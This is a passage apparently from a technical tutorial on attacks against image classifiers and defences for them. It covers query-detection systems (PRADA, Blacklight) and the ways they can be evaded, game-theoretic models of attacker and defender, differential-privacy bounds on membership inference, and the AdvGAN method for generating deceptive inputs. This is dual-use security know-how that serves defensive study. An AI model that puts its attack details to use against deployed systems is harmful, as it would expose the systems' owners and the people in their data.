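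Chen and colleagues propose keeping the scores but distorting them slightly. A score-based attacker watches the margin, which is the raw score of the top label minus that of the runner-up, and keeps any change to the picture that makes the margin fall. The defence divides margins into intervals and reverses the trend inside each one. With intervals six units wide, an attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 1 sees it rise from 1 to 5 and discards the change. The margin stays positive, so the label does not change. After an attack of 2,500 queries per picture on a standard image benchmark, the defended model still classified 80.59% of pictures correctly, compared with 67.44% for the best adversarially trained model. The defence would do little against the rival firm, however. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that someone copying a model can use only the top label, which such distortions leave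 intact.

Retraining after an attack works best if the defender can find the cause. Some methods trace a failure back to the malicious training records, which the defender can then remove. But a new model can have new faults, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe freezing a model after validation as best practice. An attacker then faces the same model on every query. Constant retraining on user input is worse because users can poison the model. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and the company took it down within 24 hours because users had poisoned it.

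### How stateful detection works

A stateful defence stores past queries and responds to suspicious sequences of them. This helps because a single query in an attack may look ordinary. Deciding which queries belong to the same sequence is the hard part.

PRADA, the detector by Juuti and colleagues, groups queries by customer account. It was designed to detect model extraction, and works in four steps:

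1. For each new query, find the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same account that received the same label. For pictures, this can be the ordinary geometric distance between two lists of pixel values.
2. Add that distance to the account's record. To save memory, keep only those pictures that are far enough from the ones already stored.
3. Once the record holds more than 100 distances, remove the outliers and calculate W, a statistic between 0 and 1 that is low when the distances do not follow a bell curve.
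4. Raise an alarm if W falls below a threshold.

PRADA relies on honest customers' pictures varying naturally, so that the distances between them follow something close to a bell curve. The extraction attacks of the time made new queries by moving earlier ones a fixed distance, so that distance recurred often. On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA raised no false alarms and detected two such attacks after 120 and 130 queries, and a third, which began with 5,000 random pictures, after 5,560. It needed between 1 and 30 megabytes of storage per customer.

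Traffic signs were harder for PRADA, which missed one of the four attacks when its threshold was low enough to avoid all false alarms. A higher threshold caught that attack but also caused many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached. These pictures were benign but very similar to each other, like the frames from a camera above an office door.

Blacklight, by Li and colleagues, is aimed at evasion and ignores accounts altogether. An attacker who is gradually adjusting a picture has to submit many near-copies of it, so Blacklight looks for near-copies among all recent queries, whoever sent them. Direct comparison would be far too slow. Li and colleagues measured 23 minutes to compare one picture of 224 by 224 pixels with a million others. Blacklight instead reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

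1. Round the pixel values, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the values in one long row and slide a window of 20 values along it. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 windows.
3. Convert each window into a number with a one-way hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards from the result. Mix in a secret value, so that outsiders cannot predict the numbers.
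4. Sort the numbers and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of entries, say 25, with any stored fingerprint.

If an attacker changes one value enough to change its rounded value, at most 20 of the 3,053 windows change, so the old and new fingerprints will usually share 49 or all 50 entries. The fingerprints of two unrelated pictures share hardly any. In tests, Blacklight detected every attack, most of them within six queries, and no attack succeeded when it rejected the queries it flagged. The attackers in those tests did not know about Blacklight, and later researchers have found ways to evade it.

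The two detectors have different weaknesses. PRADA can only analyze queries that it can attribute to one customer, and Juuti and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough accounts can defeat it. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues add that attackers can cooperate or hide their addresses, and that some services require no account. Blacklight works without accounts, but it relies on similarities between the attacker's queries, so it has nothing to match when a rival sends thousands of photographs of different people. PRADA may miss this attacker too. *D-ADD* simulated an extraction attack that sends ordinary pictures from an unrelated collection, such as clothing for a model that reads digits, and PRADA was insensitive to it. Membership inference with a single query gives neither detector a sequence to analyze.

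### Hardening and active responses

Adversarial training hardens the model by changing how it treats every input. The defender does not have to detect attackers, and the protection also works against white-box attackers. However, the model becomes slightly less accurate for every user, even if no one ever attacks it.

An active response changes the answer to a suspicious query. The defender can reject the query, ban the account, or give a false answer to mislead the attacker. Most of the burden falls on the people the detector flags, so the right choice depends on what happens to an honest person flagged by mistake.

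Li and colleagues prefer rejecting queries to banning accounts, because a ban hurts honest customers more and an attacker with spare accounts can carry on. Rejection works only if the detector catches most of the attacker's queries, since the attacker learns from every one that gets through. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues object that a rejection shows the attacker which queries the detector flags, so their defence returns the second most likely label instead.

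Misdirection seems a poor choice for face recognition. If the system rejects an employee's picture, the employee can look at the camera again, but if it returns the second most likely name, it records the employee as somebody else. It could even open the door to an impostor if the second most likely name for the impostor's picture is the manager's.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that hardening alone is never enough against an attacker who sees labels. If the model always answers truthfully, the attacker can find the boundary between two labels and follow it to a deceptive picture close to the original. The defender must therefore sometimes answer a query differently because it is part of an attack. Their proof covers one attack method, and they extend it informally to similar ones. They also conclude that these active responses are not enough on their own, because attackers adapt to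 them.

### How many alarms are false

A false alarm rate that seems negligible can be unworkable at scale. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the rival firm's numbers, which come from the attacker's half of the example.

Suppose the service receives 1,000,000 legitimate queries a day and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, producing 1,000 false alarms. If a person needs two minutes to check each one, the checking takes about 33 hours of work a day and requires more than four full-time employees.

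The rival sends 50,000 queries over 60 days, about 833 a day. If the detector flags 90% of these, it raises 750 genuine alarms. The share of alarms that are genuine is

genuine alarms / (genuine alarms + false alarms) = 750 / (750 + 1,000) ≈ 43%

An attacker who sends only 20 queries a day would produce 18 genuine alarms among 1,018, less than 2%. In the rival's case, catching 99% of the queries instead of 90% would raise the share of alarms that are genuine only from 43% to 45%. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it from 43% to 88%, so a defender at this scale should usually work on false alarms first.

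The defender's response to false alarms can increase the harm they cause. A large customer that sends 10,000 legitimate queries a day can expect ten false alarms. If the company bans an account at the first alarm, this customer will almost certainly lose service within a day.

The meaning of a published false-alarm rate also depends on what was counted. Juuti and colleagues counted one false alarm for each block of 50 queries that contained at least one alert. A million queries a day make 20,000 such blocks, so a rate of 0.1% would mean 20 false alarms a day, not the 1,000 expected if each query were counted separately. They found no false alarms on the digit model in tests with 15 simulated customers and 120 blocks per customer. Even if those 1,800 blocks are independent, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%, or about 33 false alarms a day.

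### Hosted and released models

PRADA and Blacklight both assume that users can reach the model only through the defender. PRADA extends this assumption to models that security hardware protects inside a phone or a car. A detector on the device monitors only one customer, and blocking that customer can be effective. Once a company publishes the model's parameters, users can run the model without going through the company.

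| Can the company... | Hosted | Sealed in a device | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the queries? | Yes | Only through software on the device | No |
| Limit queries or coarsen the answers? | Yes | Yes, while the seal holds | No |
| Respond to an attack in progress? | Yes | Yes, while the seal holds | No |
| Replace the model? | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, if devices accept updates | No, because old copies remain in use |
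| Rely on protection built in during training? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Once a model's parameters are published, the only defenses that still protect it are those applied before release, such as data filtering, adversarial training and differential privacy, because their effects are part of the parameters. A company that plans to publish a model trained on sensitive photographs should therefore decide before training how much accuracy it will give up for privacy. It can release a better-protected version later, but anyone who kept the first version can still attack it.

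A company that might publish its model later is in much the same position, since limits on queries today won't protect the training data after publication. Those limits also won't protect the data if someone steals a hosted model, which may happen without the company's knowledge.

### The defender's half of the worked example

The company wants to stop the rival from copying its hosted model. The numbers are again invented.

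| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep any copy below 90% agreement with the service on new photographs, without driving away honest customers. |
| Control | The training photographs, the training procedure, the content of answers, prices and limits, and the response to an alarm. No control over customers' cameras. |
| Observation | Every picture, with its account and time of arrival. Fingerprints of pictures for two days, and totals for each account for 90 days. |
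| Knowledge | Somebody may try to copy the model through paid accounts. The company does not know who, or how many accounts they have. |
| Affordable costs | One percentage point of accuracy, 50 milliseconds per query, and 100 honest queries wrongly rejected a day out of 1,000,000. |
| Timing | It can change a limit within an hour and the model every three months. It cannot take back answers it has already given. |

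Comparing this description with the attacker's rules out several defences. The detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate would reject ten times as many honest queries as the company can tolerate. Removing the confidence score would probably not stop the attacker from making an accurate copy, if Juuti and colleagues' result holds for faces.

A query limit low enough to restrict the rival could also block customers' legitimate queries. The rival needs about 833 queries a day, while a camera at a large office might send 2,000. A limit of 500 a day would disrupt that office and still let the rival collect 30,000 answers in 60 days.

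An office camera photographs the same few hundred people repeatedly, whereas the rival's 20,000 auxiliary photographs may show thousands of different faces. The company could count the different people in each account's queries and question any account with an unusually high total. Airports would also trigger this check, but there are few of them, and the company could ask them about their use in advance. The check would be much weaker against a rival with 20 accounts, which would need only about 42 queries a day from each, so the company should also make new accounts harder to open. To count people, the company would have to group their faces, which creates new sensitive data.

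### Common faults in describing a defender

- Assuming that the defender can recognise the attacker's account. A detector that works on labelled attack traffic in an experiment may never see the whole attack under one name.
- Testing false alarms on randomly chosen pictures. Li and colleagues found that successive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than honest pictures, but they measured the honest distances on random pairs from ImageNet. Successive frames from a door camera would be much closer.
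- Stopping at detection. An alarm protects nothing until somebody decides what to do about it, and the decision determines what a mistake costs.
- Reporting protection without its price. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues ask anyone who claims to have hardened a model to state the attacker, the attacker's budget and knowledge, and the model's performance on ordinary inputs. A detector that claims to work in real time should come with measurements of delay and memory on realistic hardware.
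- Giving a released model the defences of a hosted one. If a paper protects a public model by adding noise to its answers, the attacker can delete the line of code that adds the noise.

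## How to write the contest as a game

In mathematics, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, what each knows when choosing, the order in which they choose, and a payoff to each that depends on everyone's choices. The descriptions of the attacker and the defender already contain most of these parts. The table restates them in game terms for the face recognition company and the rival that wants to copy its model.

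| Part of the game | Where it comes from | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Players | One description each | The rival firm and the company |
| Moves | The attacker's access, resources and constraints; the defender's control | The rival chooses up to 50,000 pictures, each with a detectable face. The company chooses prices, limits, the content of answers and how to train the model. |
| Information | Each side's knowledge; what the defender can observe | The rival sees a name and a score for each picture. The company sees every picture and the account that sent it. |
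| Order | Timing on both sides | The company sets its rules, the rival sends queries for 60 days, and the company can change a limit within an hour. |
| Payoff | Goals minus costs | The rival wants 90% agreement for as little money as possible. The company wants agreement below 90% and few honest queries rejected. |

The last row shows that the two firms' interests conflict but are not exact opposites. If the company rejects an honest customer's picture, it loses something and the rival gains nothing. The game is therefore not zero-sum, which would require one player's gain to always equal the other's loss. Many models of attacks assume a zero-sum game, partly because the mathematics is easier.

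### The first formal game for classifiers

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between the filter's owner and a spammer. The owner gains from correct labels and loses from wrong ones, and also loses a little for each feature of a message the filter measures. The spammer gains when spam gets through and loses a little for each change made to a message. The spammer can change only spam, because other people's mail is outside the spammer's control.

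The filter in their analysis is a naive Bayes classifier. It gives each word a score, the logarithm of how much more common the word is in spam than in ordinary mail, and adds up the scores. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter labels the message spam. The spammer therefore does best to find the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total down to the threshold, and to make them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

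Suppose a message is 3 points over the threshold. Misspelling one word removes 2 points at a cost of 1, adding an innocent word removes 1.5 at a cost of 0.5, and deleting a link removes 4 at a cost of 6. The spammer should misspell the word and add the innocent one, for a total cost of 1.5, if delivery is worth more than that. With thousands of words to choose from, finding the exact lowest-cost set of changes is computationally hard, but Dalvi and colleagues give a fast method that rounds the scores and comes as close to the best answer as the user likes.

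Even a small change can do a lot of damage. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues let a spammer add one innocent word to each spam message. The accuracy of a naive Bayes filter fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50%, though this second figure varied widely between repetitions.

Once the owner knows how the spammer will respond, the owner can build a filter that accounts for it, and the spammer can then respond to that filter. Ideally, the analysis would end at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in a special case where every possible change costs the same, but computing it requires the exact probability of every message. The general problem is far too large.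 Five yes-or-no features allow 32 messages, and since a filter can label each one either way, there are more than four billion (2^32) possible filters.

Dalvi and colleagues therefore limit the game to one move each. The owner trains a filter on unaltered mail, the spammer attacks it, and the owner builds the best filter against that attack. This still assumes that both players know each other's costs and gains. They concede that this is unlikely, but think that each player can usually make a rough guess. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek consider it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, and study how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it.

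### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose a defender can choose between two defences and an attacker can choose between two attacks. The table gives invented figures for the percentage of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 90 | 20 |
| Defence B | 30 | 80 |

The attacker wants the number to be low and the defender wants it to be high. For now, nothing else matters to either of them, so the game is zero-sum.

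If the defender commits openly, the attacker answers A with attack 2, which leaves the defender with 20, or answers B with attack 1, which leaves 30. The defender should therefore choose B, which guarantees at least 30. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender answers attack 1 with A and gets 90, or answers attack 2 with B and gets 80. Changing only who commits first raises the defender's guaranteed minimum from 30 to 80.

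A paper that tests a new defence against old attacks lets the defender move second. In this game, it would report 80 or 90 for a defender who will get at most 30 after attackers study the published defence.

If the players take turns, the contest never settles. Suppose they start with defence A and attack 1, where the defender's result is 90. The attacker switches to attack 2 (20), the defender switches to B (80), the attacker goes back to attack 1 (30), and the defender goes back to A (90), which restarts the cycle. For every pair of choices, one player can do better by switching, so the game has no equilibrium in fixed choices.

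It does have one if the players can choose at random. Let the defender pick A with probability p. The expected result is 90p + 30(1 − p), or 30 + 60p, against attack 1 and 20p + 80(1 − p), or 80 − 60p, against attack 2. Both equal 55 when p = 5/12. Knowing this probability doesn't help the attacker, since both attacks do equally well. An attacker who picks each attack half the time can also hold the defender to an expected 55, whatever the defender does.

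The most important condition is that the attacker cannot learn which defence the defender has drawn. An attacker who always knew the draw would choose the best attack against it, and the defender would get 5/12 × 20 + 7/12 × 30, or about 26, which is worse than openly committing to B. Keeping the draw secret is difficult if the company draws once and uses the result for months. The attacker could identify the defence by trying attack 1 on ten pictures, expecting one success against A and seven against B. Drawing again for every query prevents this, but the company must then run both defences. If it publishes its model, the attacker can examine both defences.

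The 55 is an average, so 45% of attempts succeed. If attempts succeed independently, an impostor who can try five times has a probability of 1 − 0.55^5, about 95%, of getting through at least once. The calculation also covers only the attacks in the table. If a third attack reduced both defences to 25, no mix of A and B would score above 25 against it.

In this kind of analysis, the defender often randomises at equilibrium. Dritsoula et al. (2017) report that most games in earlier work on intrusion detection and allocating defensive resources have a single equilibrium, in which the players randomise.

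### Leader and follower

Someone who runs a spam filter cannot usually keep it secret, because spammers can send test messages and see which ones arrive. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, therefore make the defender the leader, who commits to a model, and the attacker the follower, who sees the model and then changes the data. The defender's best choice is

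w* = arg min over w of max over D′ in R(w) of L(w, D′)

Here w stands for the model's parameters, L is the defender's loss, and R(w) is the set of changed datasets that serve the attacker best once the model is known. If several serve the attacker equally well, the defender prepares for the one that causes the defender the greatest loss, so the formula contains a maximum.

The attacker has its own loss function, so the game need not be zero-sum. Brückner and Scheffer point out that a fraudster wants to make money, not to make the email provider fail as badly as possible. A defender who treats the game as zero-sum may be too pessimistic and choose badly.

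Suppose that in the two-by-two game the attacker gains one point for every point of accuracy the defender loses, but now loses 60 points for using attack 1. Against defence B, attack 1 gains 70 − 60 = 10 and attack 2 gains 20, so the attacker uses attack 2. A defender who openly commits to B now gets an accuracy of 80, while one who keeps to the zero-sum solution and draws A with probability 5/12 still gets only 55.

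This argument depends on the defender being right about the attacker's costs. If attack 1 cost 40 points instead of 60, the attacker would use it against B, and the defender would get 30.

The earlier *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) lets both players choose without seeing the other's move and gives conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium. According to their 2011 paper, a defender can safely play the equilibrium strategy only if the attacker does too, the game has only one equilibrium, and the attacker knows nothing about the chosen model. If the attacker deviates, or if the players aim for different equilibria, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both.

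The leader-follower version does not need the third condition, but it is hard to solve because every candidate model requires a new calculation of the attacker's best response. Even when all the functions are linear, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Brückner and Scheffer make the problem easier by restricting the game. Their attacker can move each message in any direction and is penalized by the squared distance moved, so the best move is always along the model's weight vector. One number per message then describes the whole attack, and standard software can find a good solution, though not necessarily the best one.

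Other researchers have made the attacker the leader, which suits only an attacker who cannot change the attack after seeing the defence.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training is a leader-follower game with zero-sum payoffs that the defender plays against a simulated attacker. The defender looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

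E is the average over training pictures x with correct labels y, and δ is the attacker's change to a picture, which can be no larger than ε. The maximum is inside the minimum because the attacker moves second and can choose a different δ for each picture and each model.

For a linear model, the attacker's best move can be calculated directly from the weights. Suppose the model calculates 2x₁ − x₂ and accepts an input if the result is positive. The input (1, 1) scores 1, so it is accepted. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.4 lowers the first and raises the second, which gives (0.6, 1.4) and a score of −0.2. If ε is the most the attacker can change each number, the best attack always lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Training against this attacker therefore favours models with small weights.

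A neural network has no such formula. The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes a step that raises the loss, moves the picture back inside the limit if needed, and repeats this several times before the defender adjusts θ. This finds a harmful δ but not necessarily the worst one, so a better attacker may be able to cause a higher loss than the one measured in training. Rios Insua and colleagues cite evidence that training against this attack is not enough for a full defence. The training also leaves out any change larger than ε, such as a hat.

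### A generator against a family of classifiers

The same formula can serve an attacker. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, consider someone who cannot send the target model a single query. This attacker knows only a family F to which the target belongs, for example all networks of a certain design, and has data similar to the target's training data. The attacker trains a generator g against a stand-in classifier f from the family:

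max over g of min over f in F of E[ loss(f(g(x, y, z)), y) ]

The generator takes a picture x, its label y and random numbers z, and produces a changed picture within a distance ε of the original. The classifier learns to label the changed pictures correctly. This setup resembles a GAN, but it has no discriminator to distinguish real pictures from generated ones. The generator's opponent is the classifier, which performs the same task as the target.

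Since the minimum is over f, each generator's score is the average loss of the classifier that resists it best. If the attacker finds the best generator and the value of the game is 2, every classifier in the family F has an average loss of at least 2 on that generator's pictures, including the target, which the attacker has never seen. A larger family weakens this guarantee because it may contain a classifier that resists better. The size of F therefore reflects how much the attacker knows, and an attacker with complete knowledge can use an F that contains only the target.

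In the two-by-two game, the order of moves made a difference of 50 points until the players randomised. Bose and colleagues prove that the order also makes no difference in their game under certain conditions. The generator must be able to represent any change within the limit, including random changes, which it produces using z. The family of classifiers must be convex, meaning that averaging the outputs of two members gives another member. The loss and the measure of distance must also be convex. Under these conditions, an equilibrium exists, and the classifier at the equilibrium is the most robust in the family against such attacks.

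Neural networks of a fixed design do not meet these conditions, since the average of two such networks is generally not another network of that design. Bose and colleagues argue that networks come close enough to be good candidates. They also say nobody has shown that the training converges for networks, a problem it shares with GAN training. The proof therefore gives a reason the method might work, but doesn't guarantee anything about a particular generator.

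The experiments used small pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, the generator could change each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. When the attacker knew the target's design but not its training data, 87.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 84.0% for the best of four existing methods. On handwritten digits, with larger changes allowed, the method tied with the best existing method at 89.5%. A generator trained against one network design also raised the error rates of four other designs from 7–11% on unaltered pictures to 80–94%. The proof does not obviously cover that result, because those targets were outside the family used in training.

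Adversarially trained targets resisted the attack much better. On a public CIFAR-10 model of this kind, the attack raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%, though this was still higher than any of the existing methods achieved. Bose and colleagues name larger datasets as a major challenge.

### Privacy games

For privacy attacks, researchers usually borrow a kind of game from cryptography. A neutral challenger hides a secret, the attacker tries to guess it, and the payoff is how much better the attacker does than chance. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define membership inference this way:

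1. The challenger draws n records at random from a population and trains a model on them.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population.
4. The attacker receives the record, access to the model, the number n and a description of the population, and guesses heads or tails.

The attacker's advantage is 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1, so it is 0 for an attacker who guesses at random and 1 for an attacker who is always right. It also equals the true positive rate (the share of members the attacker correctly identifies) minus the false positive rate (the share of fresh records the attacker wrongly calls members). An attacker with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% is right 60% of the time and has an advantage of 0.2.

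Step 3 should draw the fresh record without excluding records already in the training set. Suppose the game did exclude them, and one record made up half the population. That record would almost certainly be in the training set, so it would almost never appear as a fresh record. The attacker could say "member" whenever it appeared and have an advantage of almost 1/2 without looking at the model. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show how small differences between published games can change what they measure.

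The rules of the game can specify the threat model. The attacker receives the model's parameters in a white-box game, but in a black-box game can only call a procedure that returns the model's output, which may be just the top label. If the attacker has a query budget, the procedure counts calls and stops answering after the last permitted one.

How the record is chosen determines whose privacy the game measures. If the challenger picks it at random, the game measures the average person's risk. If the attacker picks it, the game also covers unusual people, such as the only person in the collection with a facial tattoo, whom the model may have memorised. An average can hide serious harm to a few people. For example, an attack that guesses "not a member" for everyone except the 1% of members it can identify has an advantage of only 0.01, even though it identifies those members with certainty.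 Researchers therefore often also report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

### What differential privacy guarantees

A differentially private training algorithm adds randomness so that no single record can change the result very much. Let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let Y be any set of possible models. The algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such choice,

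Pr[M(S) in Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) in Y] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, replacing one person's record with another's can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e, or about 2.72.

The bounds on an attacker follow in a few lines. Suppose that S contains the record in question and S′ has another in its place. Let Y be all the models that would lead the attacker to say "member". Then the first probability is the true positive rate T and the second is the false positive rate F, so

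T ≤ e^ε F + δ

The definition also applies with S and S′ exchanged and with Y replaced by all the models that would lead the attacker to say "not a member". That gives

1 − F ≤ e^ε (1 − T) + δ

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives (1 + e^ε)(T − F) ≤ e^ε − 1 + 2δ, and therefore

advantage = T − F ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

Salem and colleagues describe this as the tightest known bound and credit it to Humphries and colleagues. For ε = 1 and δ = 0, the bound is 1.718 / 3.718, or 0.462, so the attacker guesses correctly at most 73.1% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the first inequality limits the true positive rate to 0.272%. An earlier bound by Yeom and colleagues, e^ε − 1, is 1.718 for the same ε, which does not limit the attacker because no advantage can exceed 1.

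| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest possible advantage | Highest true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.111% |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.272% |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.739% |
| 4 | 0.964 | 5.46% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the bound guarantees almost no protection, although a real attack may be far less successful than the bound allows. At ε = 4, the advantage could be close to 1, but an attacker who must keep false positives rare could identify only about one member in 18. A small δ can matter at low false positive rates. With ε = 1, a δ of 0.001 would raise the limit on the true positive rate from 0.272% to 0.372%.

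These limits hold for any method of attack, even if the attacker knows every other record in the training set, has the model's parameters and trains as many GANs as they like.

However, the guarantee covers only one record, and a face recognition company may have ten photographs of the same person. Each photograph replaced can multiply the probabilities by up to e^ε. A guarantee of ε = 1 per photograph therefore becomes ε = 10 for the person, which is almost no guarantee. The company should define S and S′ as differing in all of one person's photographs.

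Salem and colleagues work out which guarantees carry over from one game to another. A low enough bound on the attacker's success in the differential privacy game also limits how well an attacker can infer membership or a missing attribute and, under some extra conditions, reconstruct data. It doesn't prevent an attacker from learning a general property of the training data, such as the proportion of women in it, because changing one record barely affects such a property.

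Resistance to membership inference does not imply resistance to reconstruction, even though an attacker who can reconstruct a record presumably knows it was in the training set. This is because the usual reconstruction game gives the attacker all the training records except the target, while the usual membership game does not. A comparison between two attacks can therefore depend on how much information each game gives the attacker.

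Privacy games also assume that actions happen one after another. Salem and colleagues say this makes the games a poor fit for federated learning, where many participants act at the same time.

### When the attacker's payoffs are unknown

A privacy game assumes only that the attacker wants the secret. The other games require the attacker's costs and gains, which a company seldom knows. Rios Insua and colleagues object that game theory usually treats these as common knowledge, although attackers have good reason to hide them. Some games allow private information, but the standard version still assumes that both players agree on how likely each kind of opponent is.

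They propose that the defender treat the attacker's choice as an uncertain event whose probability can depend on the defence. The defender estimates the probability p(a | d) of each attack a under each defence d, then uses these estimates to pick the defence with the highest expected payoff. To estimate the probabilities, the defender writes down the attacker's decision problem, repeatedly draws the attacker's unknown costs and beliefs at random from a plausible range, and counts how often each attack is best for the attacker.

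In the two-by-two game, suppose attack 2 carries a deduction from the attacker's payoff of between 0 and 100 points, with every value equally likely, and attack 1 carries none. Against defence A, attack 1 gains the attacker 10 and attack 2 gains 80 minus the deduction, so the attacker chooses attack 2 whenever the deduction is less than 70. The defender's expected payoff is then 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 90 = 41. Against defence B, attack 1 is always better for the attacker, and the defender gets 30. The Bayesian defender therefore chooses A, while a defender who prepares for the worst chooses B.

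With A, the defender has a 70% chance of getting 20, which is less than B guarantees. The gamble makes sense if the losses average out over many attempts, but not if the company cannot undo a mistake.

The probabilities are the weak point. A company that has seen hundreds of attempted frauds can use them to estimate the probabilities, but one that expects its first attack is mostly guessing. If neither side sees the other's choice, the defender must also estimate what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues stop at the level where the defender has no more information and assign a deliberately vague distribution there. Equilibrium analysis avoids the problem by assuming that both players already know what to expect from each other. Before relying on either method, a company should vary the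 estimated costs and check whether the recommended defence stays the same. In the example, A remains the better choice on average until the probability of attack 2 against it exceeds 6/7, or about 86%.

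## GANs used to make inputs that a model gets wrong

An attacker who trains a generator in advance does not have to search separately for each deceptive input. Training the generator requires inputs like those the target model normally receives. It also requires gradients, which the attacker can get from the target model if they have its parameters, or from a substitute model trained to imitate it.

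### Learning to make small changes

Xiao, Li and colleagues call their attack AdvGAN, and describe it in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018). Its generator G takes a photograph x instead of random numbers and outputs a change G(x), which the attacker adds to the photograph. The result, x + G(x), goes to a discriminator D and to the target model f. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms over G, while D is trained against G as in any GAN:

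L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_size

- Misclassification: L_adv = E[loss(f(x + G(x)), t)] is small when the target model gives the changed photograph the label t that the attacker wants.
- Realism: L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))] is the usual GAN formula with the changed photograph in place of a generated one. It falls when the discriminator mistakes changed photographs for real ones.
- Size: L_size = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c)] is zero until the change is larger than c, and then grows with the excess.

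If c is 2, for example, a change of size 1.5 adds nothing to the sum and a change of size 2.6 adds 0.6β. The generator makes the larger change only if the other two terms together fall by more than 0.6β.

The realism term also seems to make the attack succeed more often. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the full attack succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 91.1% without the realism term and 86.2% with only the misclassification term and a plain penalty on size. Xiao and colleagues suggest that inputs closer to real data may be harder to resist, but they do not test this explanation separately.

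The attack is called "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the model's parameters only while training the generator. If an employee copies the face recognition company's model file and the company recovers it a week later, the attacker can still use a generator trained during that week. Replacing the model might help, but only if the generator's pictures do not also fool the new one.

Once trained, AdvGAN's generator produced 1,000 deceptive inputs in under 0.01 seconds, while a method that optimises each input separately took more than three hours. But a one-step gradient method took only 0.06 seconds, so speed alone is a poor reason to choose AdvGAN over the one-step method.

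In a test on 100 larger photographs, AdvGAN made a standard image classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label every time, with changes of at most 1% of the pixel range. Crowd workers asked to pick the more realistic picture in each pair chose the altered one in 49.4% of 500 comparisons, about what guessing would give.

### AdvGAN without the parameters

An attacker without access to the target's parameters can train a substitute on the target's outputs, then train the generator against the substitute. Xiao and colleagues found that this often worked badly, because the substitute had not been trained on the generator's altered pictures and could classify them quite differently from the target. They therefore alternated between updating the generator and correcting the substitute, using the target's outputs on the generator's new pictures.

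| Target | Dataset | Success with a fixed substitute | Success with an updated substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | MNIST | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Model B | MNIST | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Model C | MNIST | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The substitute had the same design as Model C, which probably explains why the fixed version did so well against it. An attacker who guesses the design correctly may gain little from the extra queries. The paper does not give the number of queries, so a company cannot tell from these results whether its query limits would stop the attack.

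Defended models were much harder to fool. Against three kinds of adversarial training, the white-box version of the attack succeeded 5.6 to 18.7% of the time on MNIST and 13.9 to 29.5% on CIFAR-10. It beat both rival attacks in 14 of 15 comparisons. But the generators were trained against undefended models, because Xiao and colleagues assumed the attacker did not know about the defence. The results therefore show how well the attack transfers to a defended model, and an attacker who trained against that model might do better.

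One test did use the defended model itself, a published MNIST classifier that its developers had challenged others to attack. AdvGAN reduced the model's accuracy to 88.93% with access to its parameters and to 92.76% without that access. The "92.76% accuracy" in the paper's abstract is the model's accuracy under attack, though it is easy to mistake for the attack's success rate. The attack took first place among black-box entries, but the model misclassified only about 7% of digits.

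*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, warns that AdvGAN's advantage may not extend to a wider range of attacks and defences. *AdvGAN++* (2019), a follow-up to AdvGAN, starts from a classifier's internal features instead of the picture and reports higher success rates than AdvGAN.

### Entirely new inputs

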